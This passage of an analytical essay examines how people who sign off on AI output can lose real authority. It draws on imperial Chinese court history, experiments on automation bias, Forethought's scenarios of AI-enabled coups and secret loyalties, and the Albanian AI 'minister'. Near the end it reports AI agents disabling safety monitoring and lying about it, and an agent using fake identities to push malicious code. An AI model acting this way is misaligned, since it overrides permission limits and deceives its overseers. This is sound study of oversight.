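In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) finds the same problem in the government of imperial China and argues that AI is recreating it. An emperor had final authority over everything, but he could not see most of his territory or read most of the reports from it. Niu calls this a verification gap, the difference between what an office-holder must approve and what they can check independently. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a wide gap means a low E. Power then builds up among the people who filter the records, draft the replies and define good performance, while the ruler's formal position stays the same.

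Niu takes one episode or office from each of three dynasties and proposes a modern counterpart for each.

#### Punishing dissent

In 207 BC Zhao Gao, the chancellor of the Qin dynasty, brought a deer before the emperor and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked the officials around him. Some kept silent, some said it was a horse to please Zhao Gao, and some said it was a deer. The historian Sima Qian, whom Niu quotes, records that Zhao Gao later prosecuted the officials who had said "deer", after which the rest were terrified of him.

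The emperor could see the animal for himself, but the trick could work without fooling anyone. Niu interprets it as showing every official what would happen to them if they were honest. After that, the emperor could no longer rely on what officials told him about things he could not see.

The proposed AI counterpart is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. Developers train language models partly on human ratings. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, the language model learns to agree. Niu compares the reward model to Zhao Gao and cites 2023 research in which language models endorsed users' mistaken opinions.

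This is the weakest of Niu's comparisons. Zhao Gao's officials lied to the ruler to please an intermediary, while a sycophantic model pleases the user, who may be the ruler. An official who asks such a model about her favourite policy will get bad information, but her decision will still follow her own first inclination, so nobody else gains control. Control would pass to someone else if, for example, a deputy typed the question and the model agreed with the deputy.

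#### Controlling which documents arrive

After the An Lushan rebellion of 755 to 763, the Tang emperors wanted to send military orders faster than the civil service could manage, so they turned to the palace eunuchs, some of whom became commissioners for privy affairs. In Niu's account, the commissioners began as messengers and came to decide which reports the emperor saw first and which ones waited. They could sometimes influence his decisions without forging anything, for example by holding back a report of famine until he had approved a military campaign.

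Niu compares them to retrieval, the step in which many AI systems select what to read before they answer. Software turns the question and every document in an archive into lists of numbers, measures how close each document is to the question, and passes only the closest few to the language model. The user sees an answer based on those few, with no sign of what was left out. A relevant court ruling could be missing because it uses unfamiliar wording, even though nobody meant to hide it.

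This comparison is much closer. An official cannot check a document she doesn't know about, just as historians cannot easily trace the papers that Edith Wilson held back. The system may also have shaped the question before any search began. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* points out that AI systems help define what a decision is about, for instance by turning a person's need into a predicted cost or merit into a score.

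The Tang eunuchs had other sources of power, though. According to World History Encyclopedia's *Eunuchs in Ancient China*, the court put them in charge of a new palace army in the mid-eighth century, and by the ninth century they were enthroning and murdering emperors. An emperor who approved whatever they sent him may have been frightened as well as badly informed, so we can't tell from this case how much power the eunuchs gained from controlling paperwork alone.

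#### Drafting the default answer

The founder of the Ming dynasty abolished the post of chancellor in 1380 because he saw it as a threat to the throne, which left him with the chancellor's paperwork. Macmillan's *Problems with the Imperial Institution*, a textbook chapter, describes how Ming emperors turned to secretaries and eunuchs to manage it. The grand secretaries, who held only middling rank, read each incoming report and attached a slip of paper with a suggested reply. The emperor could approve the reply in red ink or write his own.

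The next dynasty, the Qing, kept the practice for routine business. Harvard University's *Imperial Rescript Draft YZ 4.8.25* explains that the secretariat might offer the emperor more than one reply, and the one he selected became the imperial order. Even then, he was choosing among answers his secretaries had thought of.

Niu argues that the drafts became the decisions because approving them was so much easier than refusing them. The emperor could approve a draft with a mark, but to refuse it he had to study the matter afresh and write an answer. An official who reviews an AI system's recommendations faces the same imbalance. She also risks more blame by overriding the system, because the mistake is hers alone if she is wrong, whereas she can point to the system if she follows a bad recommendation.

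Niu's modern example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an American lawsuit in which a lawyer filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. He didn't check the citations, perhaps because the brief looked professional. His verification gap was small, since the airline's lawyers discovered the problem when they looked for the cases and could not find them. A brief would be much harder to check if every citation were real but it left out a ruling that favored the other side, because finding that ruling takes the research that the draft was supposed to save.

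Emperors did not always lose control when secretaries drafted their decisions. 尤 (2006), in *從楊廷和到嚴嵩*, studies four chief grand secretaries under the sixteenth-century Jiajing Emperor and finds that they also carried his wishes into the bureaucracy, so that he could impose them without confronting his officials directly. Aghion and Tirole's model would predict this for a high α, because a drafter who wants what the ruler wants extends the ruler's reach. Later emperors also bypassed their secretaries. 馬 (2025), in *晚明清初文書行政內廷路線考述*, traces how secret memorials gave the last Ming emperor a fairly direct channel to his officials, and how a similar channel later came to handle much of the Qing government's business.

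The three kinds of influence came from different people in different centuries, but a single AI product can now find the documents, summarise them and draft the reply. An official who distrusts the draft may ask the same product for the evidence, and then her check is not independent of the system that wrote the draft.

### What a quiet record can show

Niu also looked for signs of this process in international data. If digital procedures absorb AI failures before the public hears of them, governments that are more digital should have fewer failures on the public record.

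The study covers ten advanced industrial democracies from 2016 to 2024. Niu measured failures by whether the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn from press reports and investigations, listed any incident for a country in a given year. Niu measured digital administration by each country's score from the year before on the United Nations' Online Service Index, which rates the range and sophistication of a government's online services. The analysis compares each country with itself over time and allows for a general trend across the years.

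When a country's score rose, it became less likely to have a recorded AI incident the following year. The estimated coefficient is −1.004 on an index that runs from 0 to 1, so a rise of 0.1 goes with a fall of about ten percentage points in the chance of any recorded incident. The estimate is imprecise (standard error 0.498) and not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A different statistical method gives a significant result, but it can use only six of the ten countries, because the other four had incidents every year or never. Niu found no clear relation between online services and the number of incidents per million people. Niu presents these results as a "plausibility probe", a check on whether the idea deserves more work.

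Even a strong result would not have shown that anyone was hiding failures. Recorded failures equal actual failures multiplied by the share that becomes public. Suppose 10 of a country's 100 failures become public one year, and only 5 failures become public the next. The country may have halved its failures to 50, with one in ten still becoming public, or it may have had 100 again, with only one in twenty becoming public. Niu acknowledges that an administration that conceals its failures leaves the same clean record as one that prevents them, and calls this "observational equivalence."

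The two measures are also only loosely connected. The index rates government services, while the database includes failures by private companies, such as crashes of self-driving cars. A better tax website would not obviously change how likely the press is to report those failures.

Niu counters the optimistic reading with two scandals from countries that score very high for digital government. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised automated debts against welfare recipients and left them to prove they did not owe the money. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag childcare-benefit claims as possible fraud. Officials could in theory review each file, but in practice the flag was almost impossible to overcome. In both countries the harm built up for a long time with little public attention.

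The scandals prove that an institution can cause serious harm while few of its failures become public, but they cannot show how often this happens. To tell whether an institution is preventing failures or concealing them, an investigator would need a count of failures that does not depend on publicity. The investigator could, for example, re-examine a random sample of closed cases and check how many of the errors found had already been made public.

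### Courtiers had interests of their own

Zhao Gao was preparing a revolt, and the Tang eunuchs used their position to install and depose emperors, but an AI system may take over decisions without aiming to. In Aghion and Tirole's formula, the subordinate's share of decisions, (1 − E) × e, depends only on what each side knows. The subordinate's motives affect how well those decisions serve the boss's interests.

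According to *Intelligent AI Delegation*, most current AI agents arguably have no hidden goals that they would pursue against their users' instructions. It expects this to change as agents begin to act for many people and organisations whose aims the other parties don't know. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) describes a system without ambition as "a perfect instrument" for whoever sets its objective, the actions it may take and the data it relies on, so even such a system need not be neutral. An operator might use this control to manipulate decisions, but a developer's ordinary design choices can also bias them.

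Park (2026) measured one such tilt in *Behavioural feasible set* by comparing versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after alignment training, in which a developer trains a model towards values such as honesty and avoiding harm. He gave both versions 20 business decisions with two options each, and varied the circumstances to give them legitimate reasons to change their recommendations. The trained version was substantially less able to change its recommendations, and leading commercial models were at least as rigid. Training also changed how the model ranked different stakeholders' interests, so a company that buys the system takes on priorities it did not choose and may not know about.

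The more strongly a model favours one option, the harder it is for a customer to change its recommendation. Park measures this difficulty as the statistical distance between the model's usual behaviour and an even split. The distance is 0.51 for a model that normally recommends an option 90% of the time, and 1.61, about three times as far, for one that recommends it 99% of the time. A customer can reword the question or supply more context, but cannot change the training that limits how far those changes shift the model.

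Another difference between a court and an AI system is that courtiers competed, so a minister who left something out of a report risked a rival mentioning it to the emperor. Park cites economic research in which competition between advocates limits selective reporting because the losing side can appeal. An institution that uses one AI system for all its files has no such rival unless someone provides one, and a blind spot in that system may affect every file in the same way.

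The lack of a motive also makes the loss of control harder to detect. Aghion and Tirole suggest that an observer can look for real authority by asking whom the decisions benefit and whom people in the organisation try to please. Those questions would have identified Zhao Gao. But if a ranking formula places certain files too low for an official to see, there may be no one who benefits and no new patron to please. An investigator who looks only for a culprit might then wrongly conclude that the official is still in charge.

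## Experiments on whether people reviewing AI work still decide

"Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is about the people who supervise automated factories and aircraft. She argued that designers automate a job because they expect a machine to do it better than a person, and then ask a person to watch the machine and step in when it fails. The operator loses skill through lack of practice. Even a motivated operator can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. If the computer decides faster and weighs more factors than the operator can, the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

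Later researchers used the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research, warns that keeping a human in the loop works only if people review AI output effectively and consistently, which they do not always do. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this concerns E, the chance that the person with the final say knows enough to judge a case. Three experiments published between August and November 2026 gave people the final say over AI output and measured what they did.

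### Judgement calls with no wrong answer

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a common assumption that AI agents do the work while experts still make the decisions that matter. This is hard to check when several answers are reasonable, because an expert who agrees with the agent may have reached the same view independently. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom*, the October 2026 paper behind that post, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin therefore chose the agent's opinions at random. The experts did not know this, so if they were deciding for themselves, their choices should not have depended on which opinion the agent was given.

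The researchers asked 50 professional analysts to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The cooperative's board wanted to know whether the programme raised productivity by about 3 to 4%, but had not defined productivity. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the choices this left to each analyst:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
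|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Changes over time, for farms in and out of the programme | Levels of productivity, with statistical adjustments |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | The full membership |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Larger producers count for more |
| Recommendation | Roll out the programme | Discontinue it |

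For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, never falsify data, and change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option.

On the first four decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The flip rate, which is how much the probability of an outcome changes when the agent's randomly assigned preference is reversed, was 72 percentage points. For example, if analysts pick yield per hectare 86% of the time when the agent favours it and 14% of the time when the agent opposes it, the flip rate is 86 − 14 = 72. Provided nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, about 72% of these decisions would have gone the other way if the agent had been assigned the opposite preference.

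According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the paper, the agent stated its view first in 77% of decisions. In 39% of all decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even when analysts had already taken a side, 60% switched if the agent disagreed, 53 points more than when it agreed.

The agent's influence on the final recommendation is less certain. Reversing the agent's preferred recommendation changed the chance that an analyst made a given recommendation by 17 percentage points (p = 0.069). If the agent had no influence, a gap at least that large would appear about 7% of the time, and researchers usually require less than 5%. The study had much less data on recommendations because each analyst made only one, compared with four analytical decisions.

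Even so, the analysts may not have controlled the conclusion. The agent's preferences on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the choices between rolling out and discontinuing, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common choice. Herdagdelen and colleagues label this analysis exploratory, so it carries less weight than a test planned in advance. But the result is plausible, because each earlier choice could move the estimate by several percentage points and the board's threshold was only 3 to 4%. An agent that got its way on the earlier decisions could therefore affect the recommendation without arguing for it.

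#### How the analysts explained their choices

Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. KIberblick adds that no analyst guessed that someone had set the agent's preferences, and that analysts who always followed the agent were as confident as the rest.

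These accounts may have been honest. A person who accepts a good argument can fairly call the conclusion her own, and Herdagdelen and colleagues could not tell whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. But an investigator who had only the written justifications would have found little sign that a coin flip had settled most of the analysis. An institution could use the same design to test its own reviewers.

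#### The analysts who worked without AI

Eleven other analysts did the same task without AI. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, 55% of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with AI. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it.

The AI may not account for the whole difference. According to another Chinese report, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), the 11 chose to work without it, so they may have differed from the other 50 in skill or effort. The group was also small, and 55% of 11 people is only six. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that people can give up many of their decisions and produce better work. A reviewer who checked these analyses for mistakes would probably have preferred the ones done with AI, and would not have noticed that the agent had chosen among the sound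 options.

Several features of the study limit how far its figures apply elsewhere. The researchers told the agent to take a side, which an ordinary agent might do less firmly. They registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had two years' experience or less in analysis. However, IT之家 reports that neither experience nor education reliably reduced the agent's influence. Even an agent with no assigned preferences chose the same five options in 91% of test runs. If many institutions used it, they might all lean the same way without anyone having chosen that.

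### One dangerous command among routine ones

Claude Code normally asks for permission before it runs a command that could change something. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), which announced an automated check that replaces most of the requests. Approving that many might be correct, since most commands are safe. To test whether people would refuse a bad one, Anthropic used a seeded error, a known fault placed among ordinary cases.

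A research company hired 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command, though approving it would not run anything harmful.

The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic gives the totals and the number of cases in which the tester and the check disagreed. Subtraction gives the rest of this table:

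| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The second row shows that these testers would have added little as a backup. Of the 116 dangerous commands that the check let through, they caught 6, or about 5%. Using both would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. People might do better if they saw only the few requests that software flagged as doubtful, but this experiment did not test that.

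Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. This looks like approval fatigue, a decline in scrutiny as requests pile up. But testers who click through quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner, so late requests may also have gone more often to people who were careless from the start. Anthropic does not report whether it placed the dangerous command at random or compared the same kinds of tester early and late.

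The 13.6% is a poor guide to how an engineer would protect her own company's database, because the testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no project of their own to lose. The comparison with the automated check also lacks a figure for how many safe commands the check blocked. That figure matters because a check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones and be useless. Anthropic was promoting the product it tested, so these results warrant more caution than the study of analysts, whose results were awkward for the company.

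Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using an AI model to grade the harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose which mode to work in, though, so the difference may partly reflect who uses each mode and what they use it for.

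#### Why users reject plans more often

Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to run a single command, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to refuse its proposals. Plans come up less often than commands, and they concern what the user wants done, which the user knows better than Claude does.

Even users who reviewed everything carefully would reject plans more often than commands, because a safe command deserves approval but a competent plan may still not suit the user. The contrast therefore does not prove that users read plans carefully and commands carelessly. Anthropic could have tested how carefully users read by placing serious faults in some plans, but it reports no such test. The figures do fit its earlier finding that people make most of the planning decisions in Claude Code and leave most of the execution to the AI. A user may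 thus have real authority over the plan but very little over the steps that carry it out, even though she formally approves both.

A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips these permission requests. Skipping them is at least more open than approving them all unread, because the settings show that nobody is reviewing the commands.

### Noticing that a system has got worse

In both of Anthropic's experiments, the AI system worked much the same throughout. Reviewers also have to notice when a reliable system becomes unreliable. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do by making an AI aid steadily worse in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a trial published in npj Digital Medicine in November.

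The 48 participants listened to recorded heart sounds and classified each one as normal or abnormal. The researchers call them physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were doctors in their first years of supervised practice and 11 were more experienced. They all learned at the start that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. They then heard 40 recordings in four blocks of ten. The researchers had edited the AI's answers so that 90% were right in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the last. In the last block, the picture of each heart sound also came from a different recording, which gave participants an extra clue.

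Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they would have done better by accepting every AI suggestion. In the other three blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than people working without it, so the bad advice was harming their judgement. In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so 58% accuracy means participants accepted its wrong answer 42% of the time.

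After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 participants said without being asked that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed. Average trust in the AI, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 3.40 to 3.03 while its accuracy fell from 90% to zero.

#### Why deciding first did not help

Half of the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's answer, and could then revise their own. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, and expect it to help because someone who has already decided should notice when the AI's answer differs. In this experiment it brought no overall improvement. In the last block, participants who decided first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, this is stronger evidence that deciding first didn't help than that it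 did harm.

This group's first answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so participants often abandoned a correct answer. Their confidence in those first answers still fell. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves when they should have doubted the AI.

A simple calculation shows why that doubt could be reasonable. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time on her own, believes the AI is right 96% of the time, and thinks the two make their mistakes independently. When they disagree, one of them must be wrong:

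- The AI is right and the doctor wrong in 0.96 × 0.20 = 19.2% of all cases.
- The doctor is right and the AI wrong in 0.04 × 0.80 = 3.2% of all cases.

So the doctor should expect the AI to be right in 19.2 of every 22.4 disagreements, or about 86%. Forming her own view first does not change this, because she has good reason to think her view is less reliable than the AI's.

The number of disagreements should have changed this doctor's mind. If the AI were as good as advertised, she would disagree with it in about two cases out of ten, but in the last block she would disagree in about eight. To notice this she would have to keep count, and the participants dealt with one recording at a time. A hospital that recorded every doctor's first answers could count the disagreements for all of them at once.

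The experiment was much simpler than work in a clinic. Participants had no patient to examine and almost no medical history, and the AI deteriorated quickly and in the same order for everyone. A real fault might be subtler or come and go, and so be harder to notice, but doctors would also have more evidence to check the AI's answer against.

### Why the reviewers gave way

A reviewer could approve something she should have refused because of fatigue, persuasion, inability to see the error or reasonable trust. The experiments help separate these causes, because the four don't fit all the results equally well.

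Fatigue is the weakest explanation for these results. The Claude Code testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early in their sessions and about 95% later, so tiredness could account for at most the 12-point difference. The medical participants who decided first kept their unaided accuracy through all 40 recordings, which they probably wouldn't have done if they were exhausted. The analysts had only five main decisions in about an hour. Rest breaks might help someone who approves hundreds of requests a day, but they wouldn't have changed most of these results.

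Only the analysts could have been persuaded, because only their agent gave an argument. The heart-sound AI gave a one-word answer, and the testers saw only a request to run a command. The analysts' agent usually gave its reasons before they had formed a view, and most of the analysts later repeated some of those reasons as their own.

Other research suggests that expertise is a weak defence against this kind of influence. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers, champion debaters and others in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, mainly because they could produce more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. An analyst arguing against Claude Code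 would face the same disadvantage.

Persuasion can also work when one option is clearly worse. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour and colleagues with 233 people, some of whom consulted AI advisers secretly instructed to promote an inferior choice. In financial decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, these advisers shifted preferences towards the worse options by up to 38 percentage points. There were two types of these advisers, and 87% of the people who consulted one type and 79% of those who consulted the other still called them helpful. So a reviewer's satisfaction with an AI system is poor evidence that it serves her aims.

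The most natural excuse for a reviewer, that they couldn't see the error, only partly fits these results. The medical participants often had the right answer and then abandoned it. Anthropic describes its planted commands as clearly dangerous, so a professional tester who read one carefully should usually have recognised the danger. The analysts had no error to find, because both options were sound.

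It matters more when people delegate work they do not fully understand. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) reports a study of 20 professionals who took the same data-science hiring test with the same AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Participants with more expertise more often split the task into parts and examined the agent's output, but finished less of the test. The group was small, and people chose how much to delegate, so the delegation may not have caused the invalid work. Still, the result is close to Bainbridge's worry, since a person who does less of the work may also understand less of what she has to check.

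That leaves reasonable trust, which is the hardest to criticise. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* sets out the case against routine human review, which is that doctors often reject correct AI suggestions in favour of their own first impressions, so a human check can lower accuracy when the AI is better. The first block of the heart-sound trial fits that argument, and the analysts' low rate of serious flaws suggests they also had good reason to rely on their agent. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts such reliance, because a boss gains less from checking a subordinate who is usually right.

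This kind of trust is reasonable only while the system is reliable, and the medical participants mostly failed to notice when it became unreliable, even though they were still listening to every recording. An office-holder can therefore sensibly decide to rely on an AI system and end up approving whatever it produces, without ever deciding to stop overseeing it.

### What the experiments did not test

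All three experiments were short, and no real farm, database or patient depended on the participants' answers. None followed senior leaders through months of real decisions. A minister or company director might read more carefully because a mistake could end her career. She might also have staff to check the advice, and would sometimes learn how earlier decisions turned out.

A leader could also become less careful over time. Schlicker and colleagues warn that long reliance on an accurate system may increase trust in it while weakening the skill needed to question it. A leader also approves work across many fields, and would know less about most of them than the analysts knew about statistics.

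The participants could also refuse the AI's advice without penalty. An analyst could choose the other option, a doctor could keep her first answer, and no manager complained about the delay. Many still followed the advice, so we might expect officials with daily targets to refuse even less often, but these experiments did not measure that. They also did not show whether a second reviewer would have caught what the first one missed or accepted the same advice for the same reasons.

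## Who holds the power behind the sign-off

An official who approves whatever an AI system proposes has lost her real authority, but her approvals don't show who has gained it. In the experiment with the analysts, the answer was simple because the researchers had set the agent's opinions. In a working institution, the power may lie with the operators, meaning the people or companies that configure, instruct, update or supply the system. It may lie with the AI system, if the system steers decisions towards something that neither its operators nor the official chose. Or nobody in particular may hold it.

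The answer affects both where an investigator should look and what would help:

| Who holds the power | What an investigator might find | What might restore human control |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Instructions, training data, updates or access rights that favour someone | Outside audits and a second supplier |
| The AI system | Actions nobody asked for, and false reports about them | Monitoring that the system cannot alter, and retraining or replacement |
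| Nobody in particular | No culprit, but few people left who could check or refuse | More staff and time, and the power to refuse |

An agency that changes its AI supplier may escape a dishonest operator. But if it has lost everyone who could check the files, it will approve the new supplier's recommendations just as easily.

### How operators steer an institution

The simplest way for an operator to influence what an official signs is to change the system prompt, the written instructions that an AI model receives before each task. The official usually does not see it. Suppose a city uses an AI system to rank bids for road repairs, and someone adds a sentence telling it to give extra weight to past work for the city. The ranking will favour existing contractors. The official will see sensible reasons for the ranking and can honestly say that she chose the top bid.

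An operator can also train a preference into the model, so that no written instruction mentions it. After the institution has tested and approved the system, an update can change how it behaves. Whoever controls access decides who can use the most capable model, who can read its logs and who can switch it off.

An auditor could read a system prompt in a few minutes and check version records to see when an update arrived. A trained preference is much harder to find, because the auditor has to infer it from the training data or the model's behaviour in many test cases. In either case, the operator usually holds the evidence, much as the doctors and families of sick leaders did.

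An operator's influence over an AI system becomes hidden power when the institution's own officers do not know about the operator's choices or cannot change them. The influence is not suspicious in itself, because somebody has to configure every AI system.

### AI-enabled coups

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a state, including an established democracy. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse an order or report it. AI systems that could do their jobs would remove this check.

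An AI army and civil service would also change how concealment ends, because a leader would depend on far fewer people who could desert him or tell outsiders what was happening. Bouteflika fell when his army chief and other supporters deserted him, and Lansing protested because he could not reach Wilson.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three dangers, which can reinforce one another.

**Singular loyalty** means that AI systems openly obey one leader. This could happen without anyone plotting it. In one scenario, an army buys robots to replace soldiers during a crisis. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict, so the robots would obey some illegal orders.

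**Secret loyalty** means that a system appears to serve an institution while working for someone else, as a spy does. Some researchers think the most likely culprit is an executive at a leading AI company. He would first replace the company's research staff with AI systems that obey him, then order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors. By the time an army tests a system it wants to buy, the loyalty may be several generations old, and the company's AI systems may have worked hard to make sure it passes.

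**Exclusive access** means that a few people can use far more capable AI than anyone else. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies of a system as efficient as a human brain, working day and night. An executive or head of state with sole access to these copies could use them for hacking, weapons design or political strategy.

In one scenario that comes especially close to a facade, most officers in an army rely on the same AI adviser. A few plotters hack it and use it to tell all the officers at once that a coup already has broad support. The officers still hold their commands and make their own choices, but they base those choices on advice the plotters wrote.

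Forethought's scenarios mostly end with an open seizure of power. Someone who secretly controlled the systems that run a government might not need one. He could leave the president and ministers in office to sign what the systems prepared, and so avoid the resistance a coup would provoke. The ministers could sincerely deny that anyone was controlling them, so questioning them would not expose him.

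#### Assumptions and objections

The argument assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as persuasion, hacking and weapons development, and that can operate robots able to replace soldiers. Singular and secret loyalties become dangerous on this scale only once governments or armies have deployed such systems widely. The argument does not require a single dominant company or a particular political system. It also does not depend on whether developers have learned to make AI pursue the goals they intend, since a plotter might succeed at first with a system that later acted against them.

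Inserting a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system took a great deal of technical work in 2025, so many people would have had to keep the secret. Forethought accepts that this was a strong protection at the time. The protection weakens as AI does more of the work, but it had not disappeared by August 2026, when Anthropic rated none of its AI research and development as fully autonomous.

Another objection is that governments would inspect the systems they buy. Forethought concedes that methods for detecting secret loyalties will improve too. Inspectors have a reasonable chance of finding a secret loyalty if they can examine the model's internal workings and training data, using AI tools about as good as the developer's own. Several evenly matched companies could check one another, but if one company is far ahead, it may be the only organisation able to vet its own product.

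Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that even a powerful leader would need other people's consent to remove some safeguards. A government, for example, cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own.

The largest gap is in the evidence, because Forethought describes no government that a secretly loyal AI system has captured. It supports its case with scenarios and with research showing that developers can train AI systems to deceive. It also counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, so people do seize power when they can. But those plotters needed human followers, so their record is a poor guide to how often someone would succeed without human followers.

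### Diella, a machine in a human's office

Albania gave a ministerial title to an AI while people kept the power, which is the reverse of a human facade. Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot for the government's online services. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as the world's first AI minister, appointed to help fight corruption in public contracts. The actor Anila Bisha later sued the government, alleging that it had used her face and voice for Diella without permission, which the government denies.

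According to the Tirana Times, the presidential decree that appointed Rama as prime minister also gave him direct responsibility for Diella. Despite Diella's title, a human therefore held the formal authority from the beginning.

Diella seems to have done little as a minister. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August 2026 that Diella would "eventually" help to monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders, and that the government had not fully explained how. This suggests that, almost a year after its appointment, Diella was not yet deciding who won contracts. Rama continued to promote it, presenting it to the United Nations General Assembly on September 25 as a way to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

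Prosecutors have been investigating the agency that built Diella, the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI). In December 2025 they accused its director and deputy director of working with criminal intermediaries to control tenders, the Tirana Times (2025) reported. Both were placed under house arrest. By August 2026 the authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets linked to the alleged scheme, but prosecutors had not indicted anyone, according to IntelliNews. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development.

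The investigation has since widened. A businessman was arrested in late August, and by October the former director had to report to prosecutors twice a month (Gazeta Shqip, *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!*). In November, Albanian Daily News' *Former Albanian Intelligence Chief Faces Two Additional Charges in AKSHI Investigation* (2026) reported that investigators suspected the scheme's money had paid for the intelligence chief's help. These are allegations, and the inquiry continues.

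Even if all the allegations prove false, the case shows why corruption remains possible under an AI minister. Someone could bribe the people who write Diella's instructions, choose its criteria or decide which bids it receives, even though Diella itself can't be bribed. A losing bidder would then have to challenge a supposedly neutral machine, while the people responsible stayed out of sight. The government has promised that Diella's decisions will be auditable. An auditor would also need a record of every change to its instructions and criteria, with the name of the person who approved it, to find out who was making the decisions.

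### AI systems that misled their overseers

In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its AI agents weakened the company's safety monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to preserve the monitoring but interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken it. One turned off automatic alerts to the security team. The other removed a connection to a monitoring system and then falsely told the user that it had not.

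A user who believed that denial would have thought the monitoring was still in place. Asking an agent about its own safeguards is therefore a weak check, like asking Bouteflika's prime minister whether the president was in charge. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent pushes on with its task too stubbornly, but had no satisfying explanation.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a more elaborate deception in July 2026, while testing how well AI agents could hack. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one exercise. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. A human maintainer had to approve the change, so the agent created several false identities and used them to press for approval. When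 someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

The maintainer's approval was a real check, and the agent tried to obtain it by influencing the maintainer. Support from several independent people is normally a reason to trust a change, but here the apparent supporters all came from one agent. An institution that counts endorsements without checking where they come from could make the same mistake. AISI credits human judgement with preventing the worst outcomes, but warns that in several cases the agents came close to succeeding.

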